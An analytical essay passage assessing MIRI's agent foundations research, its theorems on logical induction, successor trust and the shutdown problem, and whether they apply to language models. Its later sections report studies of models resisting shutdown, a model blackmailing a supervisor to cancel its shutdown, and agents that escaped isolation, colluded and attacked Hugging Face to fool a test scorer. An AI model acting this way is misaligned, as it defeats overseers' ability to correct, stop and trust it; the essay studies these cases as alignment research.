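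### How strong the evidence is

MIRI's exit is weaker evidence that agent foundations was a dead end if its leaders were likely to abandon even a sound programme. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 0.9 chance of leaving a dead end and, because they expected AGI so soon, a 0.7 chance of leaving sound work. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that agent foundations was a dead end should then become 56 per cent confident (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). If the leaders had only a 0.2 chance of leaving sound work, that person should become 82 per cent confident (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)).

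The chance was probably well above 0.2. The median researcher at MIRI expected AGI in nine years, and Soares had already ended his main effort on the 2017 work while he still had some hope for its theory. Research teams also close for reasons that have little to do with their ideas. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to solve alignment in four years, then disbanded it the following year after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. The team's closure is poor evidence that its research was a dead end.

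But 0.7 may be too high. MIRI's leaders chose not to host the team even with separate funding, and an employee said they lacked hope in agent foundations in particular. If we lower the figure to 0.6, confidence in a dead end rises to 60 per cent, which is still a fairly small change from 50.

This calculation should count the MIRI team's exit once, because the team left as a result of one decision by a few leaders. With the first pair of numbers, treating ten departures as independent would raise confidence from 50 per cent to 93. The leaders were also reacting partly to slow progress, so anyone who has already lowered their opinion of the programme because of its results should give the exit less weight.

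The fact that some researchers stayed in the field is also evidence. Suppose they had a 0.8 chance of continuing if the work was sound and a 0.6 chance if it was a dead end, the latter still high because people with specialised skills often carry on regardless. Their staying would then lower the probability of a dead end from 60 per cent to 53. This nearly cancels out the evidence from their leaders' exit, so most of the case for or against agent foundations has to come from the research itself.

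## What agent foundations produced

Researchers in agent foundations have proved theorems about several problems in MIRI's founding agenda. Critics who say the programme has no results usually mean that nobody has used those theorems to make an AI system safer. We need to know what each theorem establishes and assumes to judge that complaint.

### Beliefs as market prices

The best-known result concerns logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory cannot represent. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, the theory requires a reasoner to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if the reasoner hasn't calculated it.

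*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this demand with a weaker one. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 per cent. Each day, a slow process of deduction outputs a few more theorems. Traders place orders based on the prices, and the reasoner must accept every order at the listed price.

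Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and gains another 50 cents every day from then on. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. A trader is "efficiently computable" if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

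Restricting the demand to efficient traders makes it achievable. Philosophers have long defended probability theory by arguing that a rational person's bets should never guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact you don't can guarantee you a loss, so meeting that standard requires knowing every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that you don't keep losing to opponents with limited computing time.

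"Logical Induction" also covers sentences about the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy it, and at any other price it is false and they should sell. If a trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it will buy or sell at every price. The paper therefore requires traders to adjust their orders smoothly as the price changes, so that between the prices at which a trader buys and those at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

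The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard. The program lists all the efficient traders, combines more and more of them into a single "trading firm", and each day sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so preventing the firm from exploiting it also prevents every trader from doing so.

Many other good properties follow. Each price eventually settles, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever. A logical inductor also learns patterns long before proofs are available. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, the inductor learns to predict, by day n at the latest, that the nth run will output one of those three numbers, even if finishing the run would take centuries. If nobody can efficiently predict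 the distant digits of pi, the inductor gives each a probability of about 10 per cent of being a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their program to have two of them and proved that ten more followed. One of the remaining five is incompatible with properties the program already has.

They also described the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The program is extremely slow. Its guarantees concern the long run, so it would still count as a logical inductor if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense. No one can calculate in general when the prices become reliable. If someone could calculate the date by which the price of every provable sentence must be within a given distance of $1, they could identify unprovable sentences by checking which prices missed that date,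 but no program can identify the unprovable sentences of arithmetic.

The algorithm also has no way to choose which statements to reason about, so nobody can direct it to concentrate on one conjecture. Nor has anyone proved that it gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent needs such answers to compare the action it will take with those it won't. The researchers called their work a "partial solution", and kept that description in a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

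However, "Logical Induction" suggested an experiment in which someone would choose a narrow subject and some very simple traders, find roughly stable prices by gradient descent, and see whether the resulting program handled logical patterns well. The precedent was Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is also impossible to run, but its basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical statistics.

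### Trusting a successor

Another early result was negative. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The agent can prove that the successor will act only if the system proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it must also prove that an action is safe if the system proves it safe.

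Löb's theorem, which also defeats the program in the $5 and $10 bills puzzle, prevents this. A system that proved that all its own proofs were correct could prove everything, including "0 = 1", so its proofs would be worthless. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it keeps producing successors that share its important properties.

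The agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system that its own system can prove trustworthy. But the successor then has to give its own successor a still weaker system. An agent that started with ten levels of trust could approve only ten generations, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to keep improving.

The obstacle depends on the agent acting on proofs. Human mathematicians mostly trust their future reasoning without proving it sound, and logical inductors similarly learn to trust their later probabilities more than their current ones. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile.

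*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results of that kind. It gives conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. It also studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made its observations.

One of their assumptions is that the agent makes no mistakes about which action will look best to its future self. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated working note, relaxes this assumption and gives an argument that such errors carry over to the final result without growing. For example, if the agent loses at most 0.1 units of utility through its misjudgement, it may see a gain of at most 0.1 in modifying itself. The agent tiles in the end only if the error shrinks towards zero as it learns, which the argument doesn't guarantee.

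### The shutdown button

Work on corrigibility began mainly as a statement of a problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says that an agent should accept correction, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and build only successors that behave the same way.

Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious fixes. The first is to penalise deception, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent with a reason to deceive people would look for methods that the definition of deception had missed, and machines can be good at finding such gaps. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the designs instead used the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

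The other fix, making the agent uncertain about its goal, can fail. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. It will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

Soares and colleagues then studied a small model in which an agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, for when somebody does. They proved that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely. If the reward is too high, it will give up some utility to make a press more likely, and might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

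Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 3, and the chance of a press is p. The agent's expected value is

10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p.

If p is 50 per cent, the agent expects 6.5. Disabling the button would take away 1 and leave it with 9, so it disables the button.

A technique called utility indifference, which Armstrong developed, adds a correction to the value of shutting down. Here the right correction is 7, the difference between 10 and 3. The expected value becomes

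10(1 − p) + (3 + 7)p = 10,

which is the same for every p. Disabling the button would now reduce the agent's value from 10 to 9, so it leaves the button alone. The correction has to be right, though. If it were 12, the expected value would be 10 + 5p and the agent would want somebody to press the button.

But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a wire comes loose, and reconnecting it would lower the agent's expected utility from 10 to 9.9. The agent leaves the wire loose. It also leaves the shutdown button out of its successor if including one would lower its expected utility at all. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an explanatory article, lists three aims for the technique: the agent should want to preserve the switch, should not want to prevent a press, and should not want to cause one. The correction of 7 achieves only the second and third. Soares and colleagues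 acknowledged that they knew of no solution that met all their requirements, and called the problem "wide-open".

Other people have since taken it up. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), a philosophy paper, proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of hurting anyone. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that an AI like this has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper replies that this problem is less serious than it looks.

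The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems showing that the difficulty extends beyond the 2015 model. Agents that satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

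Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent because it values both at 10 will choose whichever one improves by 0.1. But a person with no preference between careers in law and music may still have none after a small rise in lawyers' pay. So Thornley's agent doesn't depend on a correction of exactly 7.

In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to choose between lengths more or less at random, and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose. This shows that training can produce the behaviour in very simple agents. It is much harder to tell whether training would produce the same preferences in a capable AI, and whether those preferences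 would last.

### Concepts that two minds share

Researchers have also made progress on finding human concepts in a machine's model of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains a particular concept, however differently that model works. For example, a person and an AI might make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents".

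A latent is "natural" if you can work it out from either of two observations alone and if, once you know it, neither observation helps you predict the other. The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it in any reasonably large region of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives you almost no help in predicting their motion in a distant one.

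Wentworth and Lorell proved that if the person's latent is natural, any latent the AI uses will determine it, provided that the AI's latent fully explains the connection between the two observations. This is because the AI's latent must capture everything the observations have in common, and that includes the person's latent, which can be worked out from either observation.

They also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The AI might use either observation as its latent, so a concept that is recoverable in every case must be recoverable from each observation alone.

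If the theorem's conditions hold approximately, so does its conclusion. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

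Natural latents don't always exist. A father's height and his son's are correlated, but you can't work out what explains the correlation from just one of the heights. The theorem also assumes that the person and the AI divide the world into the same observations and make the same predictions about them. A superhuman AI would predict many things better than people do, so the guarantee would apply only where people already predicted as well as the AI. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide it, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

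The paper mentions some encouraging evidence from trained networks, such as the discovery of interpretable features inside them. It gives this evidence as part of the reason to expect different minds to share concepts, and does not use it to test the theorem.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses a similar question for many variables at once. A person could file everything they know in labelled boxes and answer each question by opening only the boxes marked for it. The opened boxes must hold at least as much information as the answer, and in an ideal filing system they would hold no more, whichever combination of questions the person asked. Eisenstat shows, roughly, that two systems close to this ideal must have approximately matching contents, so two minds that organised their knowledge this efficiently would have similar concepts. But the theory takes the questions and the probabilities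 of their answers as given, and an ideal system may not exist for them.

### Worlds too big for the agent

If two agents like AIXI met, each would be trying to learn about something it had ruled out in advance. Game theorists already knew this difficulty as the "grain of truth" problem. A player can be sure of learning to predict an opponent only if its starting beliefs give some probability to the opponent's actual strategy. But the best strategy for the opponent depends on the opponent's beliefs about the player, and is usually more complicated than anything the player considered.

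In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues constructed a class of strategies that avoids the problem. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents whose beliefs cover the whole class. They also proved that certain learning agents, placed together in an unknown computable environment, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone. However, the strategies are only "limit-computable", which means that a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, but nobody can tell in general when it has finished.

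Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy studied a learner whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis leaves some things unspecified, and an opponent may choose them to be as bad as possible for the learner. Appel and Kosoy measured the learner's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start.

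Their 2025 results give conditions under which a learner's regret can grow as a power of time with an exponent below one. For example, if regret equaled time to the power 0.75, it would average 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and about 0.03 after a million. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, so the best possible rate is often unknown. They also didn't address how much computation the learner would need, a serious omission if the theory is to apply to machines with limited resources.

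### The results side by side

| Question | Result | Main limit | Applied to a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should a reasoner assign probabilities to unproved mathematics? | Logical induction: a program can set prices that no efficient trader exploits | Far too slow, and nobody can calculate when its prices become reliable | Apparently not |
| Can an agent that acts on proofs trust its successor? | Löbian obstacle: not if both use the same proof system | Does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities | Apparently not |
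| When do agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties? | Tiling results for updateless agents | Assume no mistakes about the future self's best action | Apparently not |
| How can an agent be neutral about its off switch? | Utility indifference: a correction removes the reason to prevent or cause a press | No reason to keep the switch working | Only variants, in toy settings |
| Can an agent without complete preferences be safe to shut down? | Thornley's proposal: no preference between runs of different lengths | Capable agents might not acquire or keep such preferences | Yes, small agents in gridworlds |
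| When must another mind's model contain a given concept? | Natural latents: exact conditions for a guaranteed translation | Need shared predictions, and don't always exist | Apparently not |
| Will efficient minds organise knowledge alike? | Condensation: near-ideal systems approximately match | Takes the questions and probabilities as given | Apparently not |
| How well can an agent learn in a world that it can't fully describe? | Regret bounds for robust decision making | Bounds not tight, computing cost ignored | Apparently not |
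| Can agents learn to predict one another? | Limit-computable grains of truth | No way to tell when an answer is final | Apparently not |

### What the theorems are worth

Agent foundations produced mathematical results, despite the charge that it produced none. Philosophers had known since at least 1950 that probability theory cannot handle logical uncertainty, and logical induction gave them a precise standard for handling it that a program can meet. The charge is nearly right about practical use, since the only applications to trained agents are in toy settings.

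The programme's defenders also say that it influenced how people discuss agency in AI. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to those discussions. This was a personal opinion, but the employee was willing to admit failure elsewhere, writing that MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Another forum user had asked which projects succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee answered the first question but gave no measure of success.

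There is some independent evidence that agent foundations influenced later work. Thornley's theorems build directly on the 2015 work, and *Shutdown-seeking AI* contains a comparison with it. Arb Research set out the assumptions behind the industry's mainstream method, which is to adjust models by their output. One was that "a fundamentally humanish ontology is learned", an optimistic answer to the question about diamonds in MIRI's founding agenda. Arb Research also lists a Google DeepMind study of why models resist shutdown. But anyone who deploys an AI agent may eventually wonder whether it will switch off when asked, so we can't assume that the idea for the study came from MIRI.

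Critics reply that stating a problem clearly doesn't solve it. *Corrigibility* is open to this criticism, since it consists mainly of requirements and attempts that don't meet them. Such work can still be useful. The arithmetic with 10, 3 and 7 takes a minute to follow and could stop an engineer from relying on a compensating reward to keep an off switch working. How useful the work is depends on whether real systems resemble agents that maximise expected utility.

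The limits in the table are a bigger problem for the defenders. Researchers in agent foundations wanted to understand machines that are small compared with their world and have little time to compute, but the theorems each leave out much of what made that problem hard. Logical induction needs an enormous amount of computing time, the tiling results assume that an agent judges its future self perfectly, and Appel and Kosoy do not account for the resources that computing uses.

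Such limits are normal in a new theory and would be worrying only if they never shrank. They have shrunk on two of the problems. Theorists first proved that one kind of agent cannot fully trust its successor, and have since found conditions under which another kind can. Early work on the shutdown problem produced a list of failed attempts, but researchers have now tried one proposal on trained agents. These results are the best evidence in the record that the programme can make progress, though a line of research can also keep improving its theorems without ever describing a real machine.

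Both advances were slow for a field with a deadline. The first took from 2013 to 2025 and the second from 2015 to 2024.

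## Whether the theory applies to language-model systems

Critics of agent foundations also argue that it studied the wrong thing. Most of its theorems are about ideal agents with explicit goals, but the powerful systems that arrived are language models, which learn by predicting text. Nobody wrote a goal into them, and people disagree about to what extent they have goals. If the theorems don't describe such systems, proving more theorems of this kind won't make the systems safer.

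### What the theorems assume

Three assumptions about agents are at issue. An agent has stable preferences over outcomes if it ranks possible states of the world in much the same way whenever and however someone asks. It uses explicit search if it predicts what each of its options would lead to and picks the best one. It is coherent under reflection if it approves of its own goals and reasoning when it examines them, and so would keep them or pass them on to a successor.

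| Assumption | Results that need it |
|---|---|
| Stable preferences over outcomes | Shutdown theorems, tiling results, regret bounds, agents that learn to predict one another |
| Explicit search | The Löbian obstacle and the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills, where the agent searches for proofs |
| Coherence under reflection | Tiling results |
| None of these | Logical induction, natural latents, condensation |

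The results in the bottom row are about beliefs and concepts, so they would be unaffected even if language models violated all three assumptions. The shutdown and tiling theorems are more vulnerable to such violations because they apply only to agents that behave as if they maximise something, though the agents don't need to have an explicit goal stored inside them.

Some theorems need more specific conditions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists six behind Thornley's theorem that agents will often cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. One is transitivity, which means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button. If developers trained a model to avoid tampering as an end in itself, the model would break that condition and the theorem would not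 apply to it.

The industry's mainstream method also depends on uncertain assumptions about what language models are like. Arb Research includes "no mesaoptimisers" among them, meaning that training does not produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

The best evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, in both orders. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

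Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

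Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This resembles the desire to protect one's goals that MIRI's theorists expected, though the researchers note that it does not show current models actively resisting such changes.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether these preferences extend to new cases in *Incoherent Values?*. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. After quality checks, they kept 100 ladders and had models choose between each step and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never falls as the statement improves.

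| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since losing one extra trial in twenty can be enough to fail a comparison. Models could therefore get these scores even if their preferences mostly point the right way. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, which is hard to reconcile with coherence simply growing with scale. Models of every size did better when allowed to reason before answering.

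Models also give inconsistent answers when researchers ask for the same information in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what that user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers $300 for one flight and $400 for another. If both cost $250, it should also answer that the second could cost $100 more before the user stopped preferring it. The models' average answers to the two kinds of question disagreed persistently, so random variation does not explain the gap, and no single utility function fits both. However, these were guesses about somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

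The most important question for the theory is whether a model's preferences guide what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and found that these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome each entry was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

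The models could have done better work. When the prompt directly urged them to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. Some consequences also affected their work. Work that would pay for something harmful won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no stated consequence. A model might have real preferences but not believe the sponsor was real. Still, an agent of the kind in the shutdown theorems should work harder for what it wants, and these models didn't.

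*Utility Engineering* treats leftover inconsistency in a model's preferences as random variation, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) presents evidence that those preferences change with the deployment context. If so, one model may behave like several agents with different goals. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) offers more support for using utility functions. It estimates a model's preferences for a particular task from choices with uncertain results, and these estimates describe the model's later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do.

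Together, the studies show that models' outputs are too consistent to be random, but not consistent enough for each model to have one stable ranking of outcomes. A theorem about utility maximisers might therefore describe a model fairly well within one task and badly across several.

### What happens to errors in longer tasks

An agent with a stable but mistaken goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

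error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes follow no pattern scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that language models' errors became less coherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent, even though they were about as accurate. Within one family of models, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AI failures to look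 more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model gets better at reaching its target. Suppose bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.06. Total error drops from 0.40 to 0.08, but incoherence rises from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. The model now hits its target far more often and so is closer to an ideal agent, despite its higher incoherence score.

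The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that what the training rewarded on them differed little from what people wanted. They worry that where the two do differ, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Agent-foundations researchers were most concerned with that case, and the experiments mostly did not test it.

### Switching a model off

The shutdown problem has the closest match in experiments. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

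Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions in the prompt. When models were told to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. It fell to 2 per cent in Grok 4 when the model was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had a task to finish and a warning that seemed to conflict with it. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

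The reply explains much of the result, and it fits poorly with a simple reading of the theory. An ideal agent that prefers continuing to shutting down has a reason to disable the button, however clearly people explain their wishes. A system trying to follow instructions changes its behavior once it understands them, as these models did. A theorist could answer that following instructions is itself the model's goal, but then the experiment gives little reason to expect the model to resist shutdown when the instructions are clear.

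Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the result of another experiment Thorstad describes. Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Confusion about which instruction came first would not obviously lead a model to blackmail someone.

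Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but doubts that this tells us much about catastrophes. Schlatter's task involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the prompts were clarified came from one model. A catastrophe would also make many goals harder to achieve, so an agent with a wide range of goals might have reasons to let people stop it. These points limit how far we can generalise from the experiments, and the last is also a fair objection to the theoretical argument.

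### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Some evidence comes from outside such staged experiments. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and worked together to cheat. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

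Parts of this look very much like what theorists had warned about. The agents planned in words and compared ways to defeat the checks on them. They also sought access that nobody had given them, as a means to something else. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, suggests a simpler explanation than "rogue agency". In this explanation, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This agrees with the theory, since theorists argued that agents with ordinary goals would seek power and avoid oversight because doing so would help them achieve those goals.

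Other parts fit the ideal agent poorly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and METR found a general inclination to help "peers". An agent that maximised its own score would not do this. Almost any behaviour maximises some goal if we choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, so supposing that the agents were maximising the group's success would not show that they fit the ideal.

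METR's conclusions have limits too. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the records. Their work didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell whether the agents they were studying had a lasting goal or a habit that this test brought out.

### Naming a problem and solving it

The claim that the problems agent foundations named have appeared in real systems is separate from the claim that its mathematics helps to solve them.

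The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for the first claim, and the shutdown experiments are weaker evidence for it, but neither supports the second claim. Suppose, for illustration, that agents like these had an 80 per cent chance of trying to fool a scorer. That chance depends on how OpenAI trained and tested them, and it would be the same whether or not a theorem about utility functions could help an engineer prevent such attempts. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the incident should not change anyone's confidence in the mathematics.

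The mathematics deserves only part of the credit even for naming the problems. According to Thorstad, the argument that agents with many different goals would try to preserve themselves comes from papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Both papers appeared before MIRI made agent foundations its focus. Their argument was informal, so someone could accept it without reading any theorems.

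To support the second claim, researchers would have to use a result from the theory to change how a trained model behaves, and show that this works better than the obvious alternatives. In the shutdown experiments, the obvious alternative, a clearer prompt, removed most of the resistance. The closest evidence comes from Thornley's agents, which learned in small gridworlds to be neutral about how long they ran. But Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform substantially worse, which would give companies a reason not to adopt them.

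The two claims are also independent in the other direction. If ambiguous prompts turned out to explain every case of shutdown resistance, the proof that a compensating reward can leave an agent without a reason to protect its switch would still be correct, though it would have fewer applications. Ngo's case for using theory on neural networks needs both claims, because a tool is useful only if the problem it addresses exists.

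### Would longer-running systems fit better?

Defenders of the theory can reply that it was never about chatbots. A system that works for weeks without supervision has to keep the same aim, notice when it has strayed from it, and return to it. Developers who train systems to finish such work will favour those that do this well, so the systems should come to resemble the ideal agent more closely. Cotra thinks something like this is already happening. She lists the ambition and time horizon of misaligned goals among the things that increased sharply between earlier cases of single agents cheating and the Hugging Face attack.

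The main evidence against this reply is the finding that errors become less coherent over longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. In a simple model where each step adds an independent error with a variance of 1, the variance of the total error after 100 steps is 100 without correction. If the system removes half of its accumulated error before each step, the variance never exceeds about 1.33.

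So the reply depends on whether newer systems correct themselves. Some evidence suggests they can. Averaging several attempts at a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged, and larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in most models tested. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. The leading models in the study date from 2025, so the results may not hold for agents that work for days.

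A direct test would compare several generations of models on tasks lasting an hour, a day and a week, matched as closely as possible for difficulty. Researchers would fit a utility function to the agent's choices at the start of each task. Later, in a different part of the work, they would give the agent real trade-offs, such as whether to give up progress on one aim to protect another, and measure how many of its choices the original function predicted. The instructions would have to leave these choices open, or the test would only show that the agent can follow a prompt. Researchers would also repeat every task many times and measure error-incoherence.

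If the reply is right, the predictions should be more accurate over long tasks with each new generation, and incoherence should rise less steeply with task length. The reply would be wrong about newer agents if they completed week-long tasks but a function fitted on the first day predicted only 55 per cent of their two-way choices on the last, barely better than a coin toss. They would have become more capable without moving towards the ideal agent.

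## What would show a theoretical programme to be a dead end

If AI agents that work on tasks for weeks had no stable preferences, that would count against much of agent foundations. Calling the whole programme a dead end is a stronger claim, because it means the programme would have failed even with ample time, people and money. Philosophers of science have long discussed how to judge research that hasn't succeeded yet, and their work suggests what evidence would support that claim.

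### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought we should judge whole research programmes instead of single theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Lakatos said that researchers keep a programme's core assumptions and adjust the less central ones when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict unexpected facts and at least some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if its adjustments only accommodate failed predictions. As he put it in *Science as Successful Prediction*, a new theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts.

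Astronomy has an example of each kind of patch. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it. They calculated where to look and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they supposed there was another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without one. The two patches looked equally good at first, and astronomers could tell which was better only by searching for the planets.

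A mathematical programme can produce novel facts without predicting new observations, because a definition can turn out to have properties its inventors did not plan. Logical induction was progressive in this sense, since ten of its desirable properties followed without being designed in. But those are facts about an ideal reasoner. For research that is supposed to make AI safe, novel facts about real systems matter most, and agent foundations has produced very few of them.

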